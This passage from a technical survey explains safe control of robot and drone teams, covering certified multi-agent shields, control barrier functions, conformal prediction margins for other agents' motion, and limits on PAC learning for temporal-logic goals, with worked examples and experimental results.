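- No obligation is already broken.
- Each agent i has a non-empty set of actions Rⁱ such that every joint action in R¹ × … × Rⁿ leads only to states in Wₖ, whatever chance decides.

Because the number of states is finite, the sets eventually stop shrinking. The final set is the winning region, and the sets Rⁱ found there become the agents' shields. In the crate example, suppose that both drones stay level if both move gently, but both tilt if either moves sharply. The state in which both are level then stays in the winning region, and each drone's shield allows only gentle moves.

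A contract is *certified* if its obligations together imply the team's formula and the starting state is in the winning region. By the soundness theorem, a team that starts there and takes only allowed actions satisfies the formula forever. The proof is by induction. Every allowed joint action from a state in the region leads to another state in the region, and no obligation is broken in any state there. The circular reasoning is harmless because the calculation covers every combination of allowed actions, including both drones moving at once. If the agents run without communication, each must also be able to determine its allowed actions from what it observes.

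The corridor has at least two useful contracts, one in which drone 2 always waits and one in which drone 1 does. Adalat and colleagues build a library of certified contracts before training. The learner tries them in turn and increasingly uses those with the highest team reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the team remains safe throughout training. Even if a contract in the library permits the best safe policy, the learner is not guaranteed to find it.

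The experiments tested 15 algorithmic variants in six simulated environments, with and without shields. In three of the environments, no separate shields (called factorised shields in the paper) can enforce the chosen requirement.

| Environment | Requirement | Do separate shields exist? | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Plate | A runner who has passed a door can always get back until someone reaches the goal | No | 1 of 2 |
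| RWARE (warehouse) | Empty robots make way for a robot with a requested shelf | No | 16 of 1,369 |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | Agents keep each other's reserved routes clear | No | 81 of 4,097 |
| Flatland (trains) | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | Yes | 337 of 4,097 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent makes a failed attempt to collect food | Yes | 390 of 4,097 |
| Car Platoon | All gaps stay within limits | Yes | 22 of 12,001 |

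In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open for the runner by standing on plates. A separate shield for the runner must allow for a holder stepping off at any moment, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. The certified contract obliges the holders to stay until the goal is reached, which lets the runner through. In the three environments with separate shields, contracts led to higher rewards, close to those of a shielded team under central control. The car platoon is one of these environments because its three cars, unlike those of Brorholt and colleagues, are slow and cannot reverse.

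Each experiment had only two or three learning agents. The product contains the full state of the environment and an automaton for every agent, so it will grow quickly with larger teams. Brorholt and colleagues could protect ten cars because each of their shields covers only what one car observes. Ordered guarantees have so far worked for larger teams than contracts have, though contracts allow more kinds of cooperation.

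### Barrier functions for continuous motion

A flight controller doesn't choose from a short list of actions. It sets a velocity or an acceleration many times a second. The counterpart of a shield for such systems is a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state x that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. Tumova and colleagues consider systems whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, and require

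∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the input u. The function α is increasing and zero at zero, so h can fall quickly when the system is far from danger but cannot fall at the boundary.

Suppose the drones must stay at least 6 m apart, h is their distance minus 6 m, and α(h) is 0.5h, where the 0.5 is per second. When the drones are 10 m apart, h is 4 m, so they may approach each other at no more than 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s.

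| Distance between the drones (m) | Fastest permitted approach (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 |

If they start 10 m apart and always approach at the limit, the distance between them after t seconds is 6 + 4e^(−0.5t) metres. This is about 7.5 m after two seconds and 6.5 m after four, and it never falls to 6 m.

The planner still proposes the inputs, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest permitted ones. If the planner proposes that two drones 10 m apart fly towards each other at 2 m/s each, their combined speed of 4 m/s is too high, so the filter slows each drone to 1 m/s. The constraint is linear in the input and the distance to the planner's input is quadratic, so a solver can repeat this calculation throughout the flight.

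Drones without a central computer have to divide the constraint between them, for example by each closing at no more than 1 m/s. This split works only if both drones follow it. If drone 2 approaches at 3 m/s, drone 1 has to retreat at 1 m/s. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) describes methods that assign more of the responsibility to the more agile robot.

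The example assumes that drones can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that the two together can reduce their closing speed by only 1 m/s every second. At 16 m, the rule allows them to close at 5 m/s, but they would then need 12.5 m to stop and have only 10 m before they reach the 6 m minimum. For these drones, "distance minus 6" is not a valid barrier function, and h must also include their speed. Tumova and colleagues call finding valid barrier functions under input limits a difficult and open problem.

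### Barriers that enforce deadlines

A fixed barrier enforces an "always" formula. To enforce deadlines as well, Tumova and colleagues describe barriers that change over time, of the form

b(x, t) = γ(t) + μ(x),

where μ is the STL predicate's function and γ depends only on time. If b is never negative and γ has fallen to zero or below by the deadline, μ cannot be negative at that moment, so the predicate holds.

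Suppose drone 1 is 32 m from the clinic and must be within 2 m of it in 10 seconds. Then μ, which is 2 minus the distance in metres, starts at −30. With γ(t) = 30 − 3t, keeping b at zero or above means staying within 32 − 3t metres of the clinic. This is a circle whose radius shrinks by 3 m every second and reaches 2 m at the deadline. If the drone must then remain at the clinic for another 20 seconds, γ stays at zero for that time.

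When several requirements must all hold, the designer can combine their barriers with the smooth minimum used in STL planning. A requirement with an "or", such as "one of the drones reaches the clinic", doesn't fit the standard method, because the maximum of two functions can have a kink where its rate of change is undefined. Tumova and colleagues cite two extensions, one that splits the formula into a tree of simpler requirements and one that uses mathematics for functions with kinks. Even with these extensions, barrier methods cover only part of STL.

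### Learned barriers for large teams

A team of 100 drones has 4,950 pairs to keep apart. Recent methods train a neural network to provide the barrier function instead of having someone design one for each kind of pair. They treat the team as a graph with an edge between robots close enough to interact. GCBF learns such a barrier together with a policy for each robot, and its successor GCBF+ also accounts for limits on the robots' inputs.

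*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as the controller beneath an STL planner. The barrier takes the states of M agents as input and must work in any team of at least M, so the same network can serve teams of different sizes. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions* extends the approach to teams of different kinds of robots by making the barrier depend on how each robot can move in its current state.

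A learned barrier guarantees safety only if the inequality holds in every state the team can reach, and training can check only a sample of them. Brorholt and colleagues similarly object that an earlier method, which added the barrier conditions to the training objective, encourages safe behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Without a separate proof, a learned barrier is closer to a well-trained policy than to a verified shield.

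*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual et al., 2026) models a very large swarm as a probability distribution over space and constrains that distribution. Such a constraint could limit how much of the swarm is over a given area. The paper also derives rules for individual robots that match the behaviour of the distribution as the swarm grows, and gives conditions under which each robot needs information only from robots within communication range.

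### Safe drones that don't deliver

A shield for the corridor rule doesn't ensure that any medicine arrives, because two drones that wait at the depot forever never break that rule. Designers usually leave delivery to the planner, but they can also add a deadline to the shield, since "reach the clinic within ten steps" is a safety formula. The shield then blocks any delay that would make the deadline impossible to meet, provided that the starting state is in the winning region. The GR(1) shields of Georgescu and colleagues also protect recurring goals, provided that the shields' assumptions about the environment hold.

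Barrier functions can stop a team even when the planner commands it to move. Suppose two drones meet head-on in a passage too narrow for them to pass each other. The filter slows both until they hover just over 6 m apart, where every constraint holds and neither drone can advance. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because GCBF+ is known to deadlock around them. A planner above the filter can resolve a deadlock like this by sending one drone back, but it has to detect the deadlock first.

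Constraints can also contradict each other. If drone 2 hovers over the clinic, drone 1 cannot be both within 2 m of the clinic and at least 6 m from drone 2. Once the deadline is close enough, no input satisfies both constraints and the optimisation problem has no solution. The designer can allow the filter to miss the deadline at a penalty, which protects the separation but gives up the guarantee of arrival. Computing a shield reveals such a conflict before take-off, because the starting state is outside the winning region. The barrier filter checks only the current moment, so the conflict may first appear in flight.

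Another complaint is that shields block useful actions. If every route is exposed to storms, a shield without a risk threshold keeps the drone at the depot. In Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shield allows only the least risky actions if none meets the threshold. This keeps the drone moving, but at a higher risk in those states than the designer intended.

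### When the model leaves something out

A shield protects only against events in its model. If the model leaves out gusts between the depot and the charger, the shield allows a flight between them even on a stormy day. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, as in GR(1), the drone wins by definition once the environment does something the model rules out, so the proof doesn't cover the rest of the flight.

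An advantage of shields is that they can use a far coarser model than a planner can. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build such a model for a search-and-rescue team. For the corridor rule, the model could record only whether each drone is in the corridor, next to it or elsewhere. It would then have 9 joint states instead of 36 and could ignore cargo and battery charge. A designer who is unsure whether an event can happen can add it to the list of possible outcomes, but the shield will then block more actions.

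Building even a coarse model takes work. Pranger and Könighofer cite this effort and a lack of convenient software as reasons reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes shields and connects them to standard training programs. It includes tools that generate the model automatically for a set of simple grid worlds. For other environments, the user must write the model and a function that maps each observation to one of its states. If that function maps a drone inside the corridor to a state outside it, the shield checks the wrong state.

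Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this difficulty by learning the shield itself, without being given a model or a safety formula. This could help when nobody can write down the dynamics. But the original argument for shields was that the policy didn't have to be trusted, because the component checking it was not learned, and learning the shield loses part of that advantage.

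## Bounding the motion of others from recorded data

A shield or barrier function needs a model of how everything near the drones can move. Over a town, that includes helicopters, other companies' drones, vans, and cyclists near the landing pad. Nobody can write down transition probabilities for a cyclist, and a worst-case bound on where one could be in ten seconds would cover most of the street. An operator can instead record how cyclists move, train a program to predict their paths, and measure its prediction errors. *Conformal prediction* uses these errors to calculate a margin that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability. The planner then keeps the drones clear of every position within that margin of the predicted one.

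The predictor can be any program, and its errors need not follow a normal distribution. A poor predictor widens the margins, but the guarantee still holds.

### From past errors to a margin

The operator trains the predictor on some of the recordings and sets aside K others for calibration. The two sets must be separate because a predictor is usually more accurate on paths it was trained on. For each calibration recording, the operator computes an error, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions five seconds ahead.

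The derivation assumes that the K recorded errors and the next, unknown one are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the K + 1 values is equally likely. This is true, for example, if all the paths are independent samples of the same traffic. Leaving ties aside, the new error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the K + 1 values, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is no larger than the p-th smallest recorded error exactly when its own rank is at most p, which has a probability of p/(K + 1). For a failure probability of δ, the operator therefore uses the p-th smallest recorded error as the margin, where

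p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With nine recordings and δ = 0.1, p is 9, so the margin is the largest recorded error. The new error exceeds this margin only if it is the largest of the ten values, which happens one time in ten.

A plan usually needs margins for several future steps. For ten steps and a total failure probability of 0.1, each step can have a failure probability of 0.01. With 199 recordings, p = 200 × 0.99 = 198, so the margin at each step is the 198th smallest error. With 50 recordings, 51 × 0.99 = 50.49 rounds up to 51, but there is no 51st error, so the margin is infinite and the planner can't use it. A finite margin here requires at least 99 recordings.

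The probability of 0.99 is an average over both the choice of calibration recordings and the next path. If an operator calibrates once and then flies for months, the margin from that one set of recordings may hold less than 99 percent of the time. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for this case, based on the beta distribution. With 199 recordings and the margin set to the 198th smallest error, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the margin holds at least 97.6 percent of the time.

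### Several moving agents at once

Separate guarantees for several agents combine like chance constraints at separate moments. Four agents at 95 percent each have a joint guarantee of 80 percent, because their failure probabilities may add up to 0.20 (the *union bound*). Raising the joint guarantee to 95 percent increases the minimum number of recordings from 19 to 79.

Using the union bound over time steps gives larger margins than necessary, because a prediction that is badly wrong at one step is usually wrong at the next one too. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids the union bound by giving each recording a single score. It divides the error for each agent and step by the largest error for that agent and step in the training recordings, and the score is the largest of these ratios.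 One margin for the score then covers all agents and steps.

For example, if the typical error sizes are 2 m at step 1 and 20 m at step 10, and the calibrated score is 0.9, the margins are 1.8 m and 18 m. Without dividing the errors by their typical sizes, the large errors at step 10 would also determine the margin at step 1. For four agents, ten steps and a total failure probability of 0.1, the union bound needs at least 399 recordings to give a finite margin, while the joint score needs nine.

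### Margins in an STL plan

Yu and colleagues use these margins to plan for one system that must satisfy an STL formula among other systems it can't control. They replace each predicate with its worst case within the margins. Suppose a drone must stay at least 5 m from another company's drone, and the margin for the other drone's position in eight seconds is 3 m. The plan must then keep the first drone at least 8 m from the other's predicted position. If the drone must instead stay within 20 m of a van whose margin is 3 m, the plan must keep it within 17 m of the van's predicted position.

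For predicates without such a simple worst case, the planner would have to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Yu and colleagues replace the inner problem with conditions that hold exactly at its solution, which works if the predicate functions are convex and differentiable. The result is a mixed-integer program like those for STL planning on a known map, with extra nonconvex constraints. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the others stay within their margins, in which case every predicate that the plan relies on holds, and so does the formula. The planner may still find no plan when a good one exists.

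Margins for distant steps can be so wide that following the van looks impossible, so it helps to replan as new observations arrive. But a new prediction can rule out a plan that would have worked. Yu and colleagues therefore treat a predicate as satisfied if it holds under any one of the predictions made so far. This keeps the old plan available as long as the other agents stay within the margins of every prediction. Using a joint score over all these predictions makes that sufficiently likely.

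In one simulation, a robot had to stay near a leader it did not control, avoid obstacles and reach a region on time, with an allowed failure probability of 0.15. The robot succeeded in all 1,000 runs both with a single plan and with replanning, but replanning increased planning time from 0.70 to 14.80 seconds per run. The leader's path stayed within the initial margins in 85.4 percent of trials, close to the 85 percent target. The robot succeeded more often than this because its plans were cautious. They allowed for the worst leader position within the margins, and the leader is rarely there. In another test, a heater had to keep a hall's temperature close to that of two rooms with their own controls. Replanning raised the success rate from 95.5 to 98.7 percent.

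### Assigning tasks around moving targets

Sometimes the team's task is to act on the moving agents, such as filming a herd of antelope. *UMBRELLA* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) presents a planner for such missions. The tasks are co-safe LTL formulas, and new ones can arrive during the mission, such as arresting a poacher who has been sighted.

UMBRELLA predicts each target's path with its own neural network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, and calibrates separate margins for each target. It translates the formulas into subtasks with a partial order, much as Luo and Zavlanos do, and then assigns the subtasks by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each node of the tree is a partial assignment. The search repeats four steps until its time runs out, after 10 seconds in the experiments:

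1. Follow the most promising branch, with a bonus for branches that it has rarely tried.
2. Add a next subtask whose predecessors already have robots, and try different groups of robots for it.
3. Keep the best group for each subtask according to a quick estimate, complete the assignment with a mix of random and greedy choices, and simulate it.
4. Use the result to update the values of all nodes on the branch.

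The quick estimate includes the delay that a wrong prediction could cause. This delay is the margin divided by the slowest assigned robot's speed minus the target's highest recorded speed so far. With a margin of 20 m, a robot at 12 m/s and a target at 8 m/s, the delay is 20/(12 − 8) = 5 seconds. If the robot is no faster than the target, the delay counts as infinite and the search drops the option.

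To evaluate a complete plan, the planner draws 50 sets of target paths from within the margins and computes the tasks' average completion time for each set. It then minimises the conditional value at risk, here the mean of the slowest 5 percent of these averages, which depends on only two or three samples. During the mission, the team replans when a new task arrives or when the expected result becomes more than 20 percent worse, and switches plans only if the new one is better. Robots wait for each other only at joint tasks.

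The main simulation had 12 ground and aerial robots that monitored, filmed and rescued animals in an area 800 m across. The animals moved in straight segments in scene 1 and along smooth curves in scene 2. The table gives the mean and variance of the average completion time over 500 sets of animal paths.

| Planner | Scene 1: mean (s) | Scene 1: variance (s²) | Scene 2: mean (s) | Scene 2: variance (s²) |
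|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELLA | 67.6 | 5.32 | 68.5 | 4.34 |
| UMBRELLA without margins | 72.5 | 14.32 | 71.8 | 12.59 |
| UMBRELLA without prediction | 81.9 | 12.41 | 83.0 | 17.21 |
| Luo and Zavlanos's mixed-integer program | 94.9 | 16.33 | 94.8 | 18.12 |
| Branch and bound | 92.0 | 20.13 | 87.5 | 16.24 |
| Perfect knowledge of future paths | 63.8 | 3.24 | 65.3 | 2.96 |

Zhao and colleagues report that UMBRELLA lowers the mean by 23 percent and the variance by 71 percent compared with the average of the three planners that assume each animal stays where the team last saw it. Most of the gain in speed comes from predicting how the animals move. Adding the margins lowers the mean by only another 5 to 7 percent, but it lowers the variance by 63 to 66 percent.

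In further simulations with 12 to 36 robots, 8 to 16 tasks and 3 to 9 targets, UMBRELLA found a first plan within 10 seconds and settled on a final one within 20. When two of the 12 robots failed during a mission, the others took over and finished every task, with an average completion time of 74.9 seconds. Zhao and colleagues also flew four real drones that tracked and intercepted two ground vehicles in a space 5 m across, where a motion-capture system measured all positions. The drones replanned twice and completed seven tasks in 113 seconds.

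The strongest guarantee is that any plan that respects the partial order of the subtasks satisfies the formulas, provided that the robots carry out their subtasks. The guarantee on timing is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues bound the completion time only for the robots' first subtasks, and they assume that no target will exceed its highest speed so far. For n such subtasks, the stated probability is (1 − δ)ⁿ. This is the product of the targets' separate guarantees, so it requires their prediction errors to be independent. With δ = 0.15, as in the experiments, and four subtasks with different targets, the probability is 0.52. The union bound, which doesn't require independence, gives 0.40.

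No theorem guarantees the reductions in mean and variance, which were measured on synthetic animal paths. Conformal prediction also does not assign probabilities to positions inside a margin, so the value at risk depends on how the planner draws its samples.

### When the mission differs from the recordings

The past errors may have been recorded under different conditions from those of the mission. If the operator recorded cyclists on weekday mornings and the drones fly during a street festival, the new errors are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. A margin meant to fail one time in a hundred may then fail one time in three, and more weekday recordings won't fix this.

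*Adaptive* conformal prediction widens the margins after misses during the mission and narrows them otherwise, so outcomes must be observed soon enough to guide the adjustments. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, point out that its guarantee concerns an average over time, not safety at each moment. The average can meet the target even if most of the misses occur in the first minutes of the festival, before the margins have widened.

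Rahaman and colleagues instead widen the margin before the mission by an amount that depends on how much conditions may have changed. In their tests, they measure this change by the smallest distance r such that the old and new prediction errors can be paired with no pair more than r apart. If r is 2 m, widening the margin by 2 m is enough to restore the guarantee. But a large r makes the plan very cautious, so they first try to reduce r. They assume the operator can observe a quantity that describes the conditions, such as traffic density, and train a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for any value of that quantity. The margin then has to cover only the remaining difference between the synthetic and real errors.

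Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that r cannot be set without prior knowledge, and they estimate it from a few recordings made under the new conditions or similar ones.

A February 2026 test of the method simulated a car that met two other road users in a two-lane corridor. The ten test environments differed increasingly from the original recordings, and the target was 90 percent. With a single plan made at the start, the car collided often under ordinary calibration and sometimes under synthetic errors without the extra widening. Both versions with the widening kept the car almost perfectly safe and reached the target in all ten environments. Replanning prevented many collisions even when the margins failed. Each planning step took less than half a second with up to 1,000 synthetic samples.

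The changes in this test were mild. The environments differed mainly in how far the other agents drifted sideways, and the generative model had been trained on every second one. Four of the five unseen environments therefore lay between two training environments, which is an easier test than an environment unlike any in the training data.

### When the others react

Even perfectly matched recordings can become unreliable once the drones use them. Suppose an operator records cyclists near the clinic before deliveries begin. When drones start landing there, some cyclists stop to watch and others swerve away. The new margins then change how the drones fly, and the cyclists react to that too.

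Both the STL method and UMBRELLA assume that other agents don't react to the controlled system. Yu and colleagues consider this reasonable when the system moves cautiously enough to have little effect on people. The assumption is harder to accept in another of UMBRELLA's simulations, where drones chase suspects fleeing on foot, by bicycle and by car.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle reactions by changing the plan in rounds. The first round uses a margin r wide enough to be safe. Recordings from that round give a new margin q, but q is valid only for the old plan. Suppose that a change of one metre in the margin changes the plan enough to move the others' paths by at most κ metres. The next margin r′ must then satisfy

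r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|.

If q is smaller than r and κ is below 1, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation of one drone among five others, r was 8 m, the first recordings gave q = 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6. The next margin was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or about 3.82 m. After five rounds, the margin had fallen to about 1 m.

This keeps every round safe with the chosen probability and confidence, but it requires a first margin known to be safe and a limit on how strongly the other agents react. An operator can estimate that limit from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate. The proof that the margins converge also requires κ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the drone simulation, although the margins did settle there.

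The clearest test simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, using a predictor that ignored this reaction. The margins were again supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path 90 percent of the time, but margins calibrated only once almost never did. Margins recalibrated every round without an allowance for the change of plan did as badly in the early rounds, though they later recovered. With the allowance, the margins met the target throughout. Not every failure was a collision, because a pedestrian who steps away from the car can leave the margin without being hit. In the drone simulation, every method, with or without the allowance, avoided all collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so that test doesn't show whether the allowance is necessary.

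Binny and Dixit can run their method without assuming a limit on how other agents react. They deploy the plan, record what happens, recalculate the margin, blend it with the old one, and repeat until the margin hardly changes. Their guarantee applies only once the process has converged, and their proof of convergence requires each change in the margin to cause a smaller one in the next round. They compared calibrating once on 1,000 recordings with spreading the same number over four rounds, and in one version they also retrained the predictor each round. A run counted as successful if the controlled agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

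| Method | Two agents: positions outside the margin (target 15%) | Two agents: success | Three agents: positions outside the margin (target 10%) | Three agents: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated each round | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained each round | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Ignoring reactions made the margins far too wide with two agents, which led to deadlocks. With three agents, all of which used margins, it made them far too narrow. An operator therefore can't correct for reactions just by adding a fixed amount to the margins. Recalibration alone slightly missed its target with three agents, and the margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

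These tests of shifts and reactions concern collision avoidance, not missions with several ordered tasks. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues define safety by a function of the whole trajectory, so their method could in principle use the robustness of an STL formula as that function. Extending UMBRELLA to handle reactions would be harder, because a suspect who speeds up when a drone approaches can change which robots are fast enough for the task, which can change the whole assignment.

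## What a finite number of trials can guarantee

When a team stops training, its operator would like some assurance about the learned policy, such as 95 percent confidence that no other policy's satisfaction probability is more than 0.05 higher. A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if it can give this assurance for any chosen confidence and margin, after a number of trials that depends only on these two values and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that most LTL formulas have no such algorithm. One exists exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a trace satisfies the formula.

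Any formula that is both safe and co-safe meets this condition, including "reach the clinic within ten steps". The formulas F clinic₁ and G ¬nofly₁ do not meet it, and neither does any patrol formula.

### Two towns that look the same

The proof uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart. Suppose a drone hovers at a gate with a left and a right passage, and the wind nearly always pushes it back to the gate. In town A, each attempt has probability p of getting through, and the left passage leads to the clinic while the right one leads to a courtyard with no way out. Town B swaps the two passages. The task is F clinic₁. In town A, a drone that always tries the left passage succeeds with probability 1, and one that always tries the right passage never succeeds.

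As long as every attempt ends back at the gate, the data are the same in both towns, and any choice of passage is wrong in one of them. Choosing between the passages with equal probability succeeds with probability 0.5 in both towns, which is also far from optimal. The probability that N attempts reveal the difference between the towns is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| p | Chance that 1,000 attempts reveal the difference | Attempts needed for 95 percent confidence |
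|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | 2,302 |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 230,258 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.01% | about 23 million |

The last column follows from the paper's lower bound, N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p), where δ is the allowed probability of a wrong answer. The factor of 2 is there because a blind guess is right half the time. Since the operator doesn't know p, no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough for every town.

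A simulator that can place the drone in any state doesn't help, because the revealing transition is just as rare in the simulator. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. Every such formula has a trace that can continue indefinitely while later events could still reverse the result, and they build the two environments around that trace. For G ¬nofly₁, the drone is safe while it hovers at the gate, but one of the passages leads into the no-fly zone.

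They also tested existing LTL learning algorithms on this kind of example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed more samples as p decreased to get within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability in 90 percent of runs.

Learning can still work in practice despite the theorem. If p is 0.1, 22 attempts are enough for 95 percent confidence. But after 1,000 uneventful attempts, the operator can't tell whether another 1,000 would change the choice.

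### Four ways out and their prices

A *deadline* removes the problem because nothing after it counts, which makes very rare transitions unimportant. Suppose the drone has to reach the clinic within ten steps and p is 0.001. The right passage then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.01, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most 0.01. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, a wrong guess lowers it by 0.63, and the drone needs many more attempts to avoid guessing wrong. A longer deadline therefore generally requires more training.

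Prior knowledge can replace the deadline. If the operator knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 2,302 attempts are enough at the gate. However, the trials can't confirm this bound. If the true probability is 0.00001, the guarantee no longer holds, but the data will probably still look just as the operator expects.

A *surrogate objective* replaces the formula with a score that is easier to learn. Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that a score is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any margin there is a horizon such that any two traces that agree up to it have scores within that margin of each other. A score of 0.99ⁿ for a delivery after n steps meets this condition, since later events matter less and less, and whatever happens after step 459 changes the score by less than 0.01. Reward machines and a discounted version of LTL meet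 it too. But the policy with the best score may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, as when discounting made the drone prefer the riskier corridor. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved in 2022 that no way of translating the goal of reaching a target into discounted rewards avoids this problem in every environment.

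Finally, the algorithm can report how much it has learned so far. Pranav Ashok and colleagues published a method in 2019 that runs for a chosen time and returns a policy with a bound on its distance from the best one. That bound can be 1, which is uninformative, but no smaller bound would be justified until the drone at the gate has got through a passage. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) that the method also uses a known minimum transition probability.

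### Guarantees from structural knowledge

Perez and colleagues' own algorithm works for all of LTL if the operator knows the *recurrence time* T. This is the number of steps after which, whichever memoryless policy the drone follows on the product, it has with probability at least 1 − ε entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them at least twice. The drone's recent behaviour then shows what it will keep doing forever.

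The algorithm treats any action it has tried fewer than k times as if it led straight to success, so the best policy in this optimistic model favors these actions. After k tries, the algorithm uses the observed frequencies instead. It stops when its current policy can reach only well-tried states within T steps.

The guarantee holds but can require a very large number of trials. In a small grid where a robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap, the product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the paper's formula gives k ≈ 71 million. A real drone making one move per second would need more than two years to try one action in one state that many times. Even then, the theorem only puts the policy's satisfaction probability within 6ε = 0.3 of the best possible. In simulation, the algorithm finished in about 40 minutes and every policy it returned was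 optimal, so Perez and colleagues suspect that k is much larger than necessary.

Knowing the minimum transition probability also gives an upper limit on T, but a very loose one. For this grid, with a minimum of 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps, while the true T is 19.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, need far fewer samples for patrols. They assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, each action in each state then needs

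1/p + B/ε²

samples. B limits the expected time before the drone settles into its final pattern, and p is a lower bound on the transition probabilities inside the regions where it could stay forever. With p = 0.001, B = 20 and ε = 0.05, this comes to 1,000 + 8,000 = 9,000. The method also lets the operator require a minimum probability of returning to the charger infinitely often.

Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term for patrols. In their example, one route leads to a lasting patrol with probability 0.5. The other leads to a region from which the drone can return to its target only through a transition of unknown probability, possibly zero. The second route succeeds with probability 1 if that probability is positive, however small, because the drone keeps returning, but it fails if the probability is zero. Every policy settles within two steps, so knowing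 B doesn't help.

If the task is only to reach a target, B/ε² samples are enough. This is consistent with the two-towns example, where a drone at the gate needs 1/p attempts on average to get through a passage, so B is at least 1/p.

### Learning without a known bound

If the operator can't supply a bound, the algorithm can guess one and keep lowering it. In stage k, Palasamudram and colleagues assume a minimum transition probability of 1/2ᵏ and use the same value for the margin and the allowed probability of error. The assumption holds from some stage onward. The error probabilities of those stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

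The operator doesn't know which stage that is. In tests on nine benchmark models, the policy typically stopped improving at stage 2. In one of them, the upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16. An operator who stops at stage 2 therefore probably has a good policy but no proof that it is good.

### More than one learner

With several agents, one agent may be able to prevent a learner from exploring the environment. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) studies games in which two players take turns, one trying to reach a target and the other trying to prevent it. If the second player works against the first during training, it can end every trial immediately by letting the first player reach the target, so the first player learns nothing about the rest of the game.

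A guarantee is possible if both players explore before they compete, even if neither shares its observations or learning algorithm. They need to know an upper bound L on the average time taken to reach the target when it is reached, assuming the first player responds as well and as quickly as it can. The number of samples grows with L⁷/ε¹⁰, so doubling L multiplies it by at least 128, and halving the margin ε multiplies it by more than 1,000. Asadi and colleagues describe this as the first positive result for decentralised learning with private information in such games.

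A cooperating team can be treated as a single learner, but its joint state makes the bounds much larger. Perez and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Going from one drone with 6 states and 5 actions to two drones with 36 joint states and 25 joint actions multiplies the bound by 1,080, even if T stays the same.

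### Shields built from samples

Safety during training is a different goal from finding the best policy, and it requires a model before training starts. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, shows how to build a shield from samples when the transition probabilities are unknown. The method samples every action in every state, or in a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety. It then computes an interval for each transition probability and builds a shield for the worst values in those intervals.

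The intervals are Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are valid for any sample size. If 300 attempts never end in the no-fly zone, the 95 percent interval for that transition runs from 0 to 1.2 percent. For 20 intervals to all hold at once with 95 percent confidence, each needs 99.75 percent confidence, which raises the upper end of this interval to 2.2 percent.

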